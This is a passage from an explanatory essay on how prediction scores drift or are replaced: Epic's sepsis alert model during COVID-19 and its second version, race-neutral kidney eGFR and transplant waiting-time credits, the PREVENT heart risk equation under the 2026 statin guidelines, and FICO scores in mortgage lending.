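In spring 2020 the alerts increased although the model had not changed. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, before and after each system's first COVID-19 case. They used a threshold of 6 in all four and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

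| Weeks from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 1 after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35 per cent and daily sepsis alerts rose by 43 per cent. Michigan switched the alerts off in April, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported too many alerts. Singh says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the nurses described the volume as untenable.

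One possible cause is that patients were sicker on average, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. This explains some of the rise in the percentage, but not the rise in the number of alerts. Even if none of the absent surgical patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among the 6,634 remaining patients would come to only 14 per cent, and the observed figure was 21. The timing also suggests that the change happened in two stages. Patient numbers fell first, with little change in alerts. Then, from the second week to the fifth, alerts rose by 44 per cent while patient numbers hardly changed.

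The extra alerts must therefore have come mostly from new patients or from changes in the condition of existing ones. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave died or had to move to intensive care, so a model that was working as well as ever would have given many of them high scores.

The other possible explanation is that the model no longer fit its patients. Epic had chosen the weights using records from before the pandemic, when a fever was better evidence of bacterial infection than on a ward full of COVID-19 patients. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* attributes the false alerts at Michigan to a change of this kind. Both explanations count as drift, but only the second means that a given score had become less trustworthy.

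To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare patients with the same score before and during the pandemic. If 12 in 100 patients with an alert had sepsis in 2019 and at least 12 in 100 did in April 2020, the patients were sicker. If the figure had dropped to 6, the model had become less accurate. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their study cannot settle the question. Kamran and colleagues, whose Michigan data run from October 2018 to December 2020, found an area under the curve of 0.62, almost the same as before the pandemic. This is slight evidence against a lasting collapse in accuracy, but a few weeks of poor performance could easily go unnoticed in more than two years of data.

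The two causes may also have worked together. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the first version performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more patients who had several illnesses. Sicker patients could therefore have triggered more alerts and also made the model less accurate.

Michigan could act before it knew why alerts had increased, because nurses could not keep up with them whatever the cause. Even correct alerts might have led to the wrong treatment, since hospitals had built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infection. The increase was also easy to notice, which helped. If the pandemic had lowered the scores instead, nurses would have been interrupted less and had little reason to complain, so the hospital might have taken much longer to find out.

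### Treatment that raises the score

The model can also look accurate because its inputs reflect what doctors already suspect. Suppose a doctor examines a feverish patient, suspects sepsis, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The next time the model runs, those orders are in the record, the score rises above 6, and the staff get an alert to consider sepsis. If the patient meets the formal criteria an hour later, an evaluation based only on that moment will count the alert as a successful early warning. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the answer.

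In the study by Kamran and colleagues, 3,766 of 77,582 hospital stays involved sepsis. In 85 per cent of those 3,766 stays, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers therefore measured the model's accuracy three times, discarding more of the later scores each time.

| Scores included | Area under the curve | Sepsis cases caught | Alerted stays with sepsis |
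|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row matters most for an early warning, and there the model did slightly worse than guessing. About 5 per cent of all stays involved sepsis anyway, so an alert at that stage gave staff almost no information. Earlier scores also draw on less data, so leakage may not explain the whole fall. A late alert can still be useful if it reaches a colleague who doesn't know that the first doctor suspects sepsis. But the doctor who ordered the antibiotics learns nothing new from a correct alert, and if this happens often, she has another reason to stop reading alerts.

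### How often staff respond

Alert fatigue, the declining response to frequent and mostly false alerts, is easy to predict from the Michigan figures but harder to observe, because a nurse who closes an alert may be ignoring it or may have already checked the patient. Repeated false alarms may also burden staff who take them seriously. MedCity News (2021) describes a patient of the physician Anand Habib whose lung disease caused breathlessness and a rapid heart rate, and who set off sepsis warnings two or three times a day. Habib thought the warnings distressed the nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

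*Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians* (Harrison, 2017) measured responses directly, though to a different sepsis alert. In February 2015, twelve clinicians in an intensive care unit at the Mayo Clinic agreed to acknowledge alerts by email. Real alerts appeared as a yellow icon in the records system, and simulated alerts arrived as text pages. The clinicians acknowledged 5 of the 148 real alerts (3 per cent), after a median of 274 minutes, and 80 of the 156 simulated alerts (51 per cent), after a median of 2 minutes.

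The 3 per cent figure almost certainly understates how much attention the clinicians paid, since they could see the icon and treat the patient without sending the email. They also differed in how much they used the records system. Still, the same people answered half of the pages, which suggests that the way an alert arrives matters a great deal. The number of sepsis alerts can't fully explain the low response, because there were typically only about two real ones to acknowledge per shift. When surveyed, the clinicians complained of interruptions and too much information in general, and a sepsis model adds to that existing burden.

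In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director calls alert fatigue "a very real thing" and says that Epic's model alerted for 27 per cent fewer patients than SIRS, a simple checklist of symptoms and test results. The figure comes from Epic's own analysis, but comparing the model with SIRS is fair because many hospitals that gave up the model would go back to a checklist and still have alerts.

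### The second version

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the critical Michigan study appeared. It released this second version in 2022. The new model adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and a hospital can train it on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

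Wong, Currey and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan's, just after each had switched to the new version. All four had used the first version for live alerts until then, so Michigan must have turned its alerts back on after April 2020. The first version kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new model and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers counted only scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, the new model's range was still 0.80 to 0.90. Leakage therefore seems to be a much smaller problem than it was.

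The alerts may appear more accurate than they were, because the study's definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts a cautious doctor to order both can turn a doubtful case into a confirmed one. Recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch, so this feedback effect was probably small.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem. They ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system, without showing clinicians the scores. The area under the curve was 0.89 on the definition of sepsis that the model had learned to predict, and 0.85 and 0.94 on two others. The first figure did not fall when they excluded scores recorded after an order for cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate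 test. They conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before staff recognised sepsis, which seems a little generous given the lactate result.

Most of the new model's alerts are still false. When the four systems set the threshold to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of visits with an alert involved sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old model. At Mass General Brigham, the corresponding figure for the new model was 20 per cent.

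Even these percentages may overstate the model's accuracy, because they count each stay once, while staff may see many alerts during a stay. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) calculated accuracy both ways at three hospitals near Boston, using a version of the model without local training. When they counted each stay once, the area under the curve was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they checked every hour whether a high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, the area fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly method is harsh, because it counts a warning nine hours ahead as false, but it is closer to what a nurse would see if alerts kept appearing.

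Hospitals often mute further alerts about a patient for several hours to protect nurses' attention. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, and recommend such measures. Tuttle and colleagues found that the mute also reduced the area under the curve to 0.53. They think an early false alert often silenced a later, correct one.

Switching versions also requires a new threshold. The recommended range for the old model was 5 to 8, but Epic suggested starting with 25 for initial evaluations of the new one. At the four health systems, the threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 to 37. At Mass General Brigham, more than a fifth of all visits reached a score of 9, so keeping the old threshold of 6 would have flagged at least that many.

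TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis in which Epic's sepsis model had an average area under the curve of 0.65. An Epic spokesperson replied that most of the studies concerned first-generation models, and cited the new version's results from the four health systems. The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because many hospitals were still using the first version in 2025.

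### Whether a better model regained attention

None of these evaluations of the second version measured how often clinicians responded to its alerts. Two ran the model silently, so clinicians had no alerts to respond to. The four health systems changed which model triggered the alerts but kept the rest of the procedure the same, so any change in how quickly staff reacted would have been fairly easy to interpret.

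Attention to alerts might not recover by itself after the model improves. Suppose an update doubles the share of flagged patients who have sepsis from 10 to 20 per cent. A nurse who checks 20 flagged patients should then find four cases on average, up from two. But about one time in five she will find two or fewer and conclude that nothing has changed. If she has stopped checking flagged patients, she is even less likely to notice the improvement. Unlike the participants in the algorithm-aversion experiments, who gave up a model that outperformed them, she may have had good reason to discount the old alerts, and her habit becomes a mistake only after the update.

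The hospital may also use the improvement to catch more cases instead of reducing false alarms. When the new model at Michigan was set to catch 60 per cent of cases, its alerts were correct about 13 per cent of the time. In the 2021 study, the old model caught 33 per cent of cases and its alerts were correct 12 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently and included different patients. But it suggests that a hospital could find many more septic patients without its nurses seeing any improvement in the accuracy of the alerts.

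There is also little evidence that patients benefit. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that linked Epic's model to better outcomes. In that study, which used billing codes to identify sepsis, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44 per cent lower after the alert was introduced. If the alert led staff to record more mild cases, the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even without better treatment.

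Hospitals had nonetheless come to depend on the alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the four health systems needed a working sepsis model for patient care.

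## Medical formulas replaced on purpose: kidney function and heart risk

The four health systems that switched to Epic's second sepsis model each needed a new alert threshold, because a score of 6 no longer meant the same thing. American medicine faced the same problem nationally when expert bodies replaced two published formulas, one that estimates how well a person's kidneys work and one that estimates the risk of a heart attack or stroke. Both new formulas leave out race, which the old ones used. The main kidney threshold stayed the same, and hospitals searched old records to compensate patients for lost time. The heart thresholds changed with the formula, and nobody reopened earlier decisions.

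### A kidney estimate that depended on race

The best measure of kidney disease is the glomerular filtration rate, the speed at which the kidneys filter blood. It is hard to measure directly, so doctors estimate it from a blood test for creatinine, a waste product that builds up as the kidneys fail. The estimate is called eGFR, and a lower figure means worse kidney function.

Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, trace the equations back to 1999, when researchers published the first one that doctors used widely. For the same creatinine, age and sex, early versions gave Black patients an estimate 21 per cent higher than anyone else's. The researchers justified this by claiming that Black people have more muscle on average, since muscle produces creatinine. A later equation reduced the increase to 16 per cent. For a man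 with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, it was

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^(age),

multiplied by 1.159 if he was Black. That multiplier is the race coefficient.

The equation gives a 55-year-old Black man with a creatinine level of 3.44 an eGFR of 22. Without the race coefficient, his eGFR would be about 19, the same as that of a white man of his age with the same blood test.

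In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended an equation without race. Its developers did not just delete the coefficient. They fitted the whole equation again, which changed the other numbers too:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^(−1.2) × 0.9938^(age).

For the same man this gives 20.2, between the two old figures. The change lowered his estimate by about 8 per cent and raised the white man's slightly.

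The task force's decision followed a long dispute among kidney specialists. Some thought that dropping race would sacrifice accuracy to politics. Others answered that sorting patients into "Black" and "not Black", regardless of ancestry or circumstances, had never been good science. The national transplant network (OPTN) warns in *Frequently asked questions about implementation of the requirement for race-neutral eGFR calculations* (2023) that the coefficient could overestimate Black patients' kidney function by as much as 16 per cent. But 16 per cent is the full size of the coefficient, so this figure treats the whole adjustment as error, while the refitted equation implies a smaller error.

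### The limit of 20

A few points of eGFR matter most to patients who will need a transplant. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, bases priority partly on waiting time. *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2023) quotes the rule for adults, whose waiting time starts on the earliest of three dates: when the patient joins the list with an eGFR of 20 or less, when the eGFR of a patient already on the list falls to 20, or when regular dialysis begins.

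Unlike the judges in Kentucky, a doctor can't override this threshold with a phone call. With an eGFR of 22, the man in the example could not start accruing waiting time for a kidney, while a white man with identical blood test results could. The wait averages three to five years, so a late start could mean years more on dialysis.

The network's board banned race-based estimates in June 2022, effective 27 July. The ban protected future candidates but did little for those already waiting. Hospitals could correct some candidates' starting dates, but to no earlier than the day the candidate joined the list. The inflated estimates had often delayed listing too, because doctors commonly refer patients for a transplant at about the same level of 20.

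### Giving back waiting time

The board went further in December 2022, giving every kidney programme a year from 5 January 2023 to search its list for Black candidates whose waiting time the old equations had delayed, and to ask the network to backdate it. According to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, programmes also had to write to all their candidates before and after the search, and confirm to the network that they had finished.

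Hospitals had to search for the people affected because the network's data could not identify them. The network did not record which equation a hospital had used, and it collected eGFR values only if they were 20 or lower, while the results that had kept people from starting to accrue waiting time were all above 20.

At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, where Obayemi and colleagues followed the process, staff searched each candidate's medical records by hand for the oldest test with a race-based estimate above 20 and a race-neutral estimate of 20 or less. For the race-neutral estimate, they could do a new calculation or use the figure for non-Black patients if the old laboratory report included it. The man in the example could have qualified with the 19 on his old report, even though the 2021 equation puts him just over the limit.

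The rule was also generous in counting waiting time from the date of the old test, as if the patient would have joined the list that day. Normally, a candidate who isn't on dialysis gains no waiting time before joining, however low the eGFR. Some patients would have taken months to complete the evaluation, but nobody can know how long each would have taken, and counting only from the actual date of joining would have ignored the delay the equation caused.

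### More transplants, then a plateau

Howell reports that by July 2023 hospitals had completed 6,103 modifications, but only 12 of the 232 active programmes had confirmed that they were finished. The number of modifications reached 14,494 by January 2024. AP's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) describes a study of transplants up to June 2025, by which time more than 21,000 Black candidates had received credit.

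The median gain was 1.7 years, but some people gained much more. At Northwestern, the mean was 2.7 years and the longest credit was 21 years. The American Kidney Fund's *Removing race from kidney tests increases Black patient transplants* describes Craig Merritt, who learned in 2023 that he had four years of credit and received a kidney a few days later.

The researchers compared transplant rates before and after January 2023. Among Black candidates, the rate rose immediately by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings and then levelled off. The rate for other candidates did not change significantly, which makes other causes of the rise less likely. During the study, 7,484 people with credits received a kidney, but many of them would have got one anyway, so the change in the rate is a better measure of the policy's effect.

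That finding also bears on whether the correction hurt other patients. A credit moves one person up the list without adding a kidney to the supply, so someone else should have to wait longer. Doctors who wrote a commentary on the study said its results refuted this fear. Rohan Khazanchi, who led the study, was more cautious. He told Oza (2026), in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*, that other patients may have lost nothing because more kidneys became available in those years. Without the policy, the larger supply might have raised those patients' transplant rate.

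By 2026 the gains had stalled. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund explains that the policy has finished making up for a historical wrong. A single round of credits would produce this pattern, since people who move to the front of the list get their transplants and leave it. Hospitals must still check the old tests of each new candidate, but according to committee notes from OPTN (2024), hospitals were handling fewer cases after the first year. In *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, Poff (2025) gave the network's board a proposal for monitoring whether hospitals keep doing these checks.

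### Candidates without old test results

At Northwestern, the network's list contained 274 Black candidates to check, and 109 of them received credit. The hospital could not find a qualifying test for another 104. Of the remaining 61, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. Two other hospitals gave credit to 26 per cent and 54 per cent of their candidates.

Nationally, fewer than one in three Black candidates received any. One reason is that many people first learn they have kidney disease when their kidneys fail and they need emergency dialysis. If nobody had tested them before, the race coefficient had not delayed them, so there was no delay to correct. Others had been tested, but at a clinic or emergency department whose records the transplant hospital could not see. Obayemi and colleagues also cite reports that some clinics erased their old race-based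 results, which patients needed as evidence.

The credits therefore went mostly to people who had regular medical care and whose hospitals were willing to search through records. Khazanchi worries that this may have worsened a different inequality, between those patients and people who became ill suddenly or had never seen a specialist.

The policy could do even less for people who never joined a list, because they had no waiting time to correct. NYU Langone Health's *Most People Seeking a Kidney Transplant Never Reach the Waitlist* (2026) reports on 720,348 patients of all races whom doctors had referred for a transplant. Nearly half never began the evaluation, and only 19 per cent completed it. Some of the Black patients in this group may have lost their best chance of a transplant because of an inflated estimate, perhaps because they became too ill while they waited for a referral.

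### Decisions that did not change with the estimate

Far more people have chronic kidney disease than need a transplant, and their doctors use eGFR to help decide when to refer them to a specialist. Stanford's hospitals adopted the new equation in December 2021. Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* examines the records of more than 547,000 adults from 2019 to 2023. After the switch, rates of referral and of visits to kidney specialists did not change for Black patients or anyone else.

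Doctors may have relied more on the trend in a patient's results, or on other signs of disease, than on a single figure. A shortage of specialists or a lack of insurance could also have kept the rates flat, whatever the doctors wanted. In either case, the new estimate made its clearest difference where a rule used it directly to set a date.

Even that effect was modest for people joining the list. The share of new Black candidates who qualified for waiting time through dialysis fell from 61 per cent in the year before the ban to 55 per cent in the year after. Howell notes that this fall could be part of a longer trend.

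Some users have kept an older formula. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations were still urging colleagues to stop using the Cockcroft-Gault equation for medication decisions. So a patient can have one kidney estimate for diagnosis and another for drug dosing.

### A heart score that gives lower risks

From 2013, American doctors estimated the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke with the pooled cohort equations. The American Heart Association released a replacement, PREVENT, in November 2023. Vitone's *New risk equation could mean preventive statins for far fewer Americans* reports a comparison of the two in adults aged 40 to 75. The old equations put their average risk at 8 per cent and PREVENT put it at 4. For Black adults the figures were 11 and 5 per cent, and for people aged 70 to 75 they were 23 and 10.

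The main reason is the age of the data. The pooled cohort equations were based on decades-old records from too narrow a range of people. Heart disease has since changed, and from 2014 onwards several studies found that the old equations overestimated risk. This is the kind of drift that Anna's clinic experienced. PREVENT uses more recent data and also accounts for kidney function and whether the patient already takes a statin.

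The new heart equation also leaves out race, but this has the opposite effect to the change in kidney care. The old kidney equations made Black patients look healthier than others with the same test results, so removing race moved them closer to qualifying for a transplant. Because the old heart equations usually made Black patients look more at risk, they became less likely to qualify for a statin when race was removed.

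### Projections with the old thresholds

In 2024 two research groups studied what would happen if doctors adopted PREVENT but kept the existing thresholds. The study reported in Harvard Medical School's *What Will the New Cardiovascular Risk Calculator Mean for Patients?* found that the number of adults with a statin recommendation would fall from 81.8 million to 67.5 million. Anderson and colleagues, whose study Vitone describes, found that it would fall from 45.4 million to 28.3 million.

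The losses are similar in number, but they are 17 per cent of the total in one study and 38 per cent in the other. The Harvard group covered ages 30 to 79 and counted everyone who was taking a statin or had a recommendation for one, so people already on the drug stayed in the count even if the new score no longer supported treatment. Anderson and colleagues covered ages 40 to 75, and their loss includes 4.1 million current users. Without those users it would be 13 million, slightly less than Harvard's figure. This reconciles the two studies only roughly, because they used different age ranges and survey years.

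The Harvard group also projected that 15.8 million people would lose a recommendation for statins or blood pressure drugs, and that they would have 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years, about one for every 150 people. There would be nearly 58,000 fewer cases of diabetes, because statins slightly raise the risk of it. Raj Manrai, the study's senior author, warned against changing the risk estimate without reconsidering the treatment threshold.

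Doctors could do this for more than two years because PREVENT was available online, and some were using it before the guideline committees had endorsed it or changed any threshold.

### The March 2026 guideline

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology changed several rules at once in a new guideline issued in March 2026. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the previous guideline, from 2018. Both guidelines have a stronger recommendation (class 1) and a weaker one (class 2). With a class 2 recommendation, a doctor and patient are more likely to weigh the choice together.

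| | 2018 guideline | 2026 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | Pooled cohort | PREVENT |
| Ages at which the score applies | 40–75 | 30–79 |
| Stronger recommendation | Ten-year risk of 7.5% or more | Ten-year risk of 5% or more |
| Weaker recommendation | Ten-year risk of 5% or more | Ten-year risk of 3% or more |
| New routes to the weaker one, ages 30–59 | | 30-year risk of 10% or more, or LDL cholesterol of 160–189 |

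Some people qualify for a statin without any risk score, such as those with diabetes or very high LDL, the kind of cholesterol that statins lower. The 2026 guideline added people with moderate or severe chronic kidney disease to this group, so the kidney equation, which the heart committee did not write, now affects heart treatment too. Under the old equation, a 55-year-old Black man might have had an eGFR of 62. The new one gives him about 57. A lasting result below 60 counts as moderate disease, so he could qualify for a statin because the equation changed.

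### One patient under the old and new rules

Daniel, an invented patient, is 52 and has no diabetes, kidney disease or unusually high cholesterol. Like the average adult in Anderson's study, he has a ten-year risk of 8 per cent on the pooled cohort equations and 4 per cent on PREVENT. His 30-year risk on PREVENT is 18 per cent.

| Rules in use | Ten-year risk | Thresholds (stronger / weaker) | Result for Daniel |
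|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 guideline | 8% | 7.5% / 5% | Stronger recommendation |
| PREVENT with the 2018 thresholds | 4% | 7.5% / 5% | None |
| 2026 guideline | 4% | 5% / 3% | Weaker recommendation |

If Daniel's doctor tried PREVENT early, his recommendation disappeared and then came back, as Anna's did, but it came back weaker. He now qualifies on both his ten-year and 30-year risk, so he would keep the weaker recommendation even if his ten-year risk were only 2 per cent.

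Whether Daniel gets a statin may depend on where he lives. Diao and colleagues point out that health systems have not settled on which class of recommendation to apply. A system that reminds its doctors only about the stronger class would treat him as no longer having a recommendation, while one that also includes the weaker class would list him for a conversation about statins.

### Reconciling the 2026 estimates

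Diao and colleagues applied both guidelines to survey data on 24,199 adults. If one counts only the stronger recommendation, the number of Americans taking a statin or advised to take one fell by 3.0 million, from 77.5 million to 74.5 million. If one also counts the weaker recommendation, as all the reports of a large expansion do, the number rose by 20.8 million, from 86.2 million to 107.0 million.

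Switching to PREVENT while keeping the 7.5 per cent threshold removed 10.4 million people from the stronger recommendation, and lowering the threshold to 5 per cent restored 7.4 million. The net loss of 3 million would have been larger without the wider age range, which added about 2.3 million people. Among people aged 40 to 75, whom the old score already covered, the net loss was 5.3 million.

No comparable split exists for the weaker recommendation, but most of its growth came from the 30-year criterion. Patient Care's *2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline Expands Statin Eligibility to 21.5 Million More US Adults* (2026) describes a second study by Anderson and colleagues, which gives an idea of how many people the criterion added. Among adults whose ten-year risk is below 3 per cent, 13.7 million qualify because of their 30-year risk and 5.4 million because of their LDL cholesterol. The total of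 19.1 million is close to the 21.5 million adults who are newly eligible, but these need not be the same people, since some of the 19.1 million would have qualified under the old equations.

Anderson and colleagues put the new total at 87.5 million, almost 20 million below Diao and colleagues' 107.0 million. Most of the gap arises because Diao and colleagues included people who had already had a heart attack, a stroke or similar disease. Without those roughly 15.7 million people, their total is about 91 million. They also treated kidney disease as a reason for a statin under both guidelines, so they would have missed anyone who gained a recommendation because of the change in how the guidelines treat kidney disease.

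Two other studies also found a large rise:

- The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* covers adults without heart disease who were not taking any drug to lower their cholesterol. The share eligible rose from 26 to 41 per cent, or by nearly 25 million people.
- Managed Healthcare Executive's *New cholesterol guideline expands treatment eligibility to 55% of U.S. adults* (2026) reports an analysis by Epic Research of more than 21 million patient records, in which the share rose from 41.3 to 54.6 per cent. It compares the old threshold for the stronger recommendation, 7.5 per cent, with the new one for the weaker, 3 per cent. That makes the expansion look larger than a comparison of like with like would.

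In the Epic analysis, only 0.6 per cent of patients lost their eligibility, but 47.5 per cent of those were Black, compared with 11.6 per cent of all patients. This implies that about 2.5 per cent of Black patients lost eligibility, compared with 0.4 per cent of other patients. Similarly, Diao and colleagues found that, under the stronger recommendation, the share of adults who qualified for or already took a statin fell by 4.3 percentage points among Black adults and 1.5 points among white adults. Because Black Americans also die of heart disease at higher rates, a score that ignores race may reduce treatment for a group with greater need.

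### Recommended statins and statins taken

All these studies count the people a rule covers, many of whom do not take a statin. Under the 2018 guideline, only about half of the 77.5 million people in Diao's count were taking one. Even that share overstates how many followed the advice, because the count includes all current users, whether or not the guideline recommended a statin for them. The gap is wider under the new guideline. In Anderson's figures, 87.5 million adults without heart disease are eligible for a statin and about 27.5 million take one, so some 60 million are not taking a statin that the guideline recommends for them.

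Some of them have declined the drug, and others have never discussed it with a doctor. A doctor may also have considered family history or a scan of the arteries as well as the score. The studies do not distinguish these cases, so they cannot show how much of the gap is under-reliance. They do suggest that if eligibility changed for 14 or 20 million people, far fewer would start or stop treatment. In the Harvard group's projection, for example, Black adults would lose more recommendations than white adults but would not have disproportionately more heart attacks and strokes. The researchers think this is because fewer of them were already getting the drugs.

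A lower score gives people who already take a statin a reason to stop. Anderson advised doctors to explain that the earlier treatment was not a mistake, because it was based on the best data available in 2013. He also said that a patient who stops now might need the drug again in five years, since risk rises with age. None of the 2026 studies measured how many people stopped or started taking statins after the guideline changed.

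### Correcting the past and resetting the rule

The transplant network could give kidney patients back some of what they lost because waiting time is a number in a database. It could work out when a patient's wait should have started, change the date, and improve the patient's chances of a transplant the next day. A man who took statins for ten years because of an inflated score has no such record to correct. Adjusting the score also won't help a woman who had a heart attack after hers was too low, and nobody can tell whether a statin would have prevented it.

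The two professions also judged their old formulas differently. The transplant network treated the race coefficient as a wrong to identifiable people, who had lost places on the waiting list to others. Anderson described the pooled cohort equations as good science that had aged. But studies had been finding fault with the equations for a decade before the guideline dropped them, and patients kept receiving recommendations based on their scores. Any harm was mostly unnecessary pills and a few extra cases of diabetes, spread across millions of people who would never know they were affected.

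The kidney threshold had to stay at 20, because the correction was meant to give Black patients the same access as others with equally damaged kidneys. The right threshold for heart risk was less clear, because it depended on what the earlier committees had intended. If they had wanted to treat people with a true risk of at least 7.5 per cent, the same threshold would have done that better with a more accurate score, and the 14 to 17 million people who lost a recommendation should never have had one. If they had wanted to treat roughly the people whom the old score picked out, the threshold had to be lowered.

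The 2026 guideline goes beyond both of these aims because it brings in people neither rule would have covered. Their ten-year risk averages 3.1 per cent, compared with 6.1 per cent for those who were already eligible. If a statin prevents a quarter of heart attacks and strokes, doctors would have to treat about 130 of the newly eligible people for ten years to prevent one heart attack or stroke, compared with about 66 of those already eligible. Supporters reply that ten years is too short, since damage to the arteries builds up over a lifetime and early treatment can reduce it. Their case depends partly on the 30-year score, whose accuracy Diao and colleagues could not check because the national survey doesn't follow people for that long.

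## Credit scores in American mortgage lending

Committees chose to replace the kidney and heart formulas, but the meaning of a credit score can change even if its formula stays the same for decades, because lenders who rely on it may start making different loans. Some economists think this happened in American mortgage lending before the financial crisis, and that it helps explain why investors were so surprised by their losses. Since 2014 the two companies that buy most ordinary mortgages have been trying to replace the score itself, and by late 2026 they had only partly succeeded.

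### What a FICO score predicts

Mortgage lenders usually use a score from software by the Fair Isaac Corporation, known as FICO. Three credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) each apply the software to their own records, so one person can have three different scores. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) explain in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that the score reflects a person's credit history, such as the types of credit they use and how much they owe, but not their income or savings. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800. A higher score means a lower chance of trouble, from one missed payment to bankruptcy, within two years.

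Mortgages often last much longer than two years. Rajan and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which the score's ability to predict mortgage defaults fell by about a quarter over three to five years.

The score also only ranks people by their risk of default. A score of 620 doesn't correspond to any fixed chance of default, so anyone who wants to know the chance has to estimate it from earlier loans to people with that score. That estimate can become badly wrong even if the ranking stays correct.

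### How the score became part of the rules

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy most conventional mortgages from lenders and package them into securities for investors. They have required a version of the score now called Classic FICO for nearly 30 years, according to their *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative Partner Playbook* (2026). Lenders take the middle of each borrower's three bureau scores, and the lowest of these middle scores becomes the score for the loan. A couple with middle scores of 712 and 668 applies with a 668, even if the partner with the higher score earns all the money.

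National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update* reports that Fannie Mae's automated underwriting system required a loan to have a credit score of at least 620 until November 2025. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also charge fees that depend on the score, so a few points can change what a borrower pays. For loans that other firms turned into securities, rating agencies used the scores in statistical models to estimate how many borrowers would default. Those estimates helped determine the ratings that investors relied on.

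### Information that a buyer cannot see

A lender can learn things that the credit score leaves out. A loan officer may learn that an applicant's employer is about to close, or that an appraiser has exaggerated the value of the house. Rajan and colleagues call this soft information, because the lender can't prove it to anyone else. Credit scores and tax returns are hard information, which a buyer of the loan can check.

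Suppose 100 people with a score of 620 apply for mortgages, and half have a 5 per cent chance of default while the rest have a 15 per cent chance. A lender who interviews everyone and turns away the riskier half sees 5 per cent of its loans default. A lender who stops interviewing and accepts everyone sees 10 per cent default at the same score. A model fitted to the first lender's loans would predict only half of the second lender's defaults.

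Whether interviews are worthwhile depends on who bears the losses. Suppose each loan brings in $7,500 and each default costs $70,000. A loan to a safer applicant, with a 5% chance of default, then has an expected profit of $4,000 (7,500 − 0.05 × 70,000). A loan to a riskier applicant, with a 15% chance, has an expected loss of $3,000. Interviews cost $200 each, and it takes two on average to find one riskier applicant, for a total of $400.

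If the lender sells a random 30 per cent of its loans to investors who trust it to screen applicants, they will pay $4,000 more than the amount lent for each loan. Turning away a riskier applicant then saves the lender an average of $2,100 on loans it would have kept and loses it an average of $1,200 in profit from sales. The net gain of $900 exceeds the cost of the interviews. If the lender sells 85 per cent of its loans, turning the applicant away saves only $450 and loses $3,400, so the lender would rather make the loan even if interviews were free.

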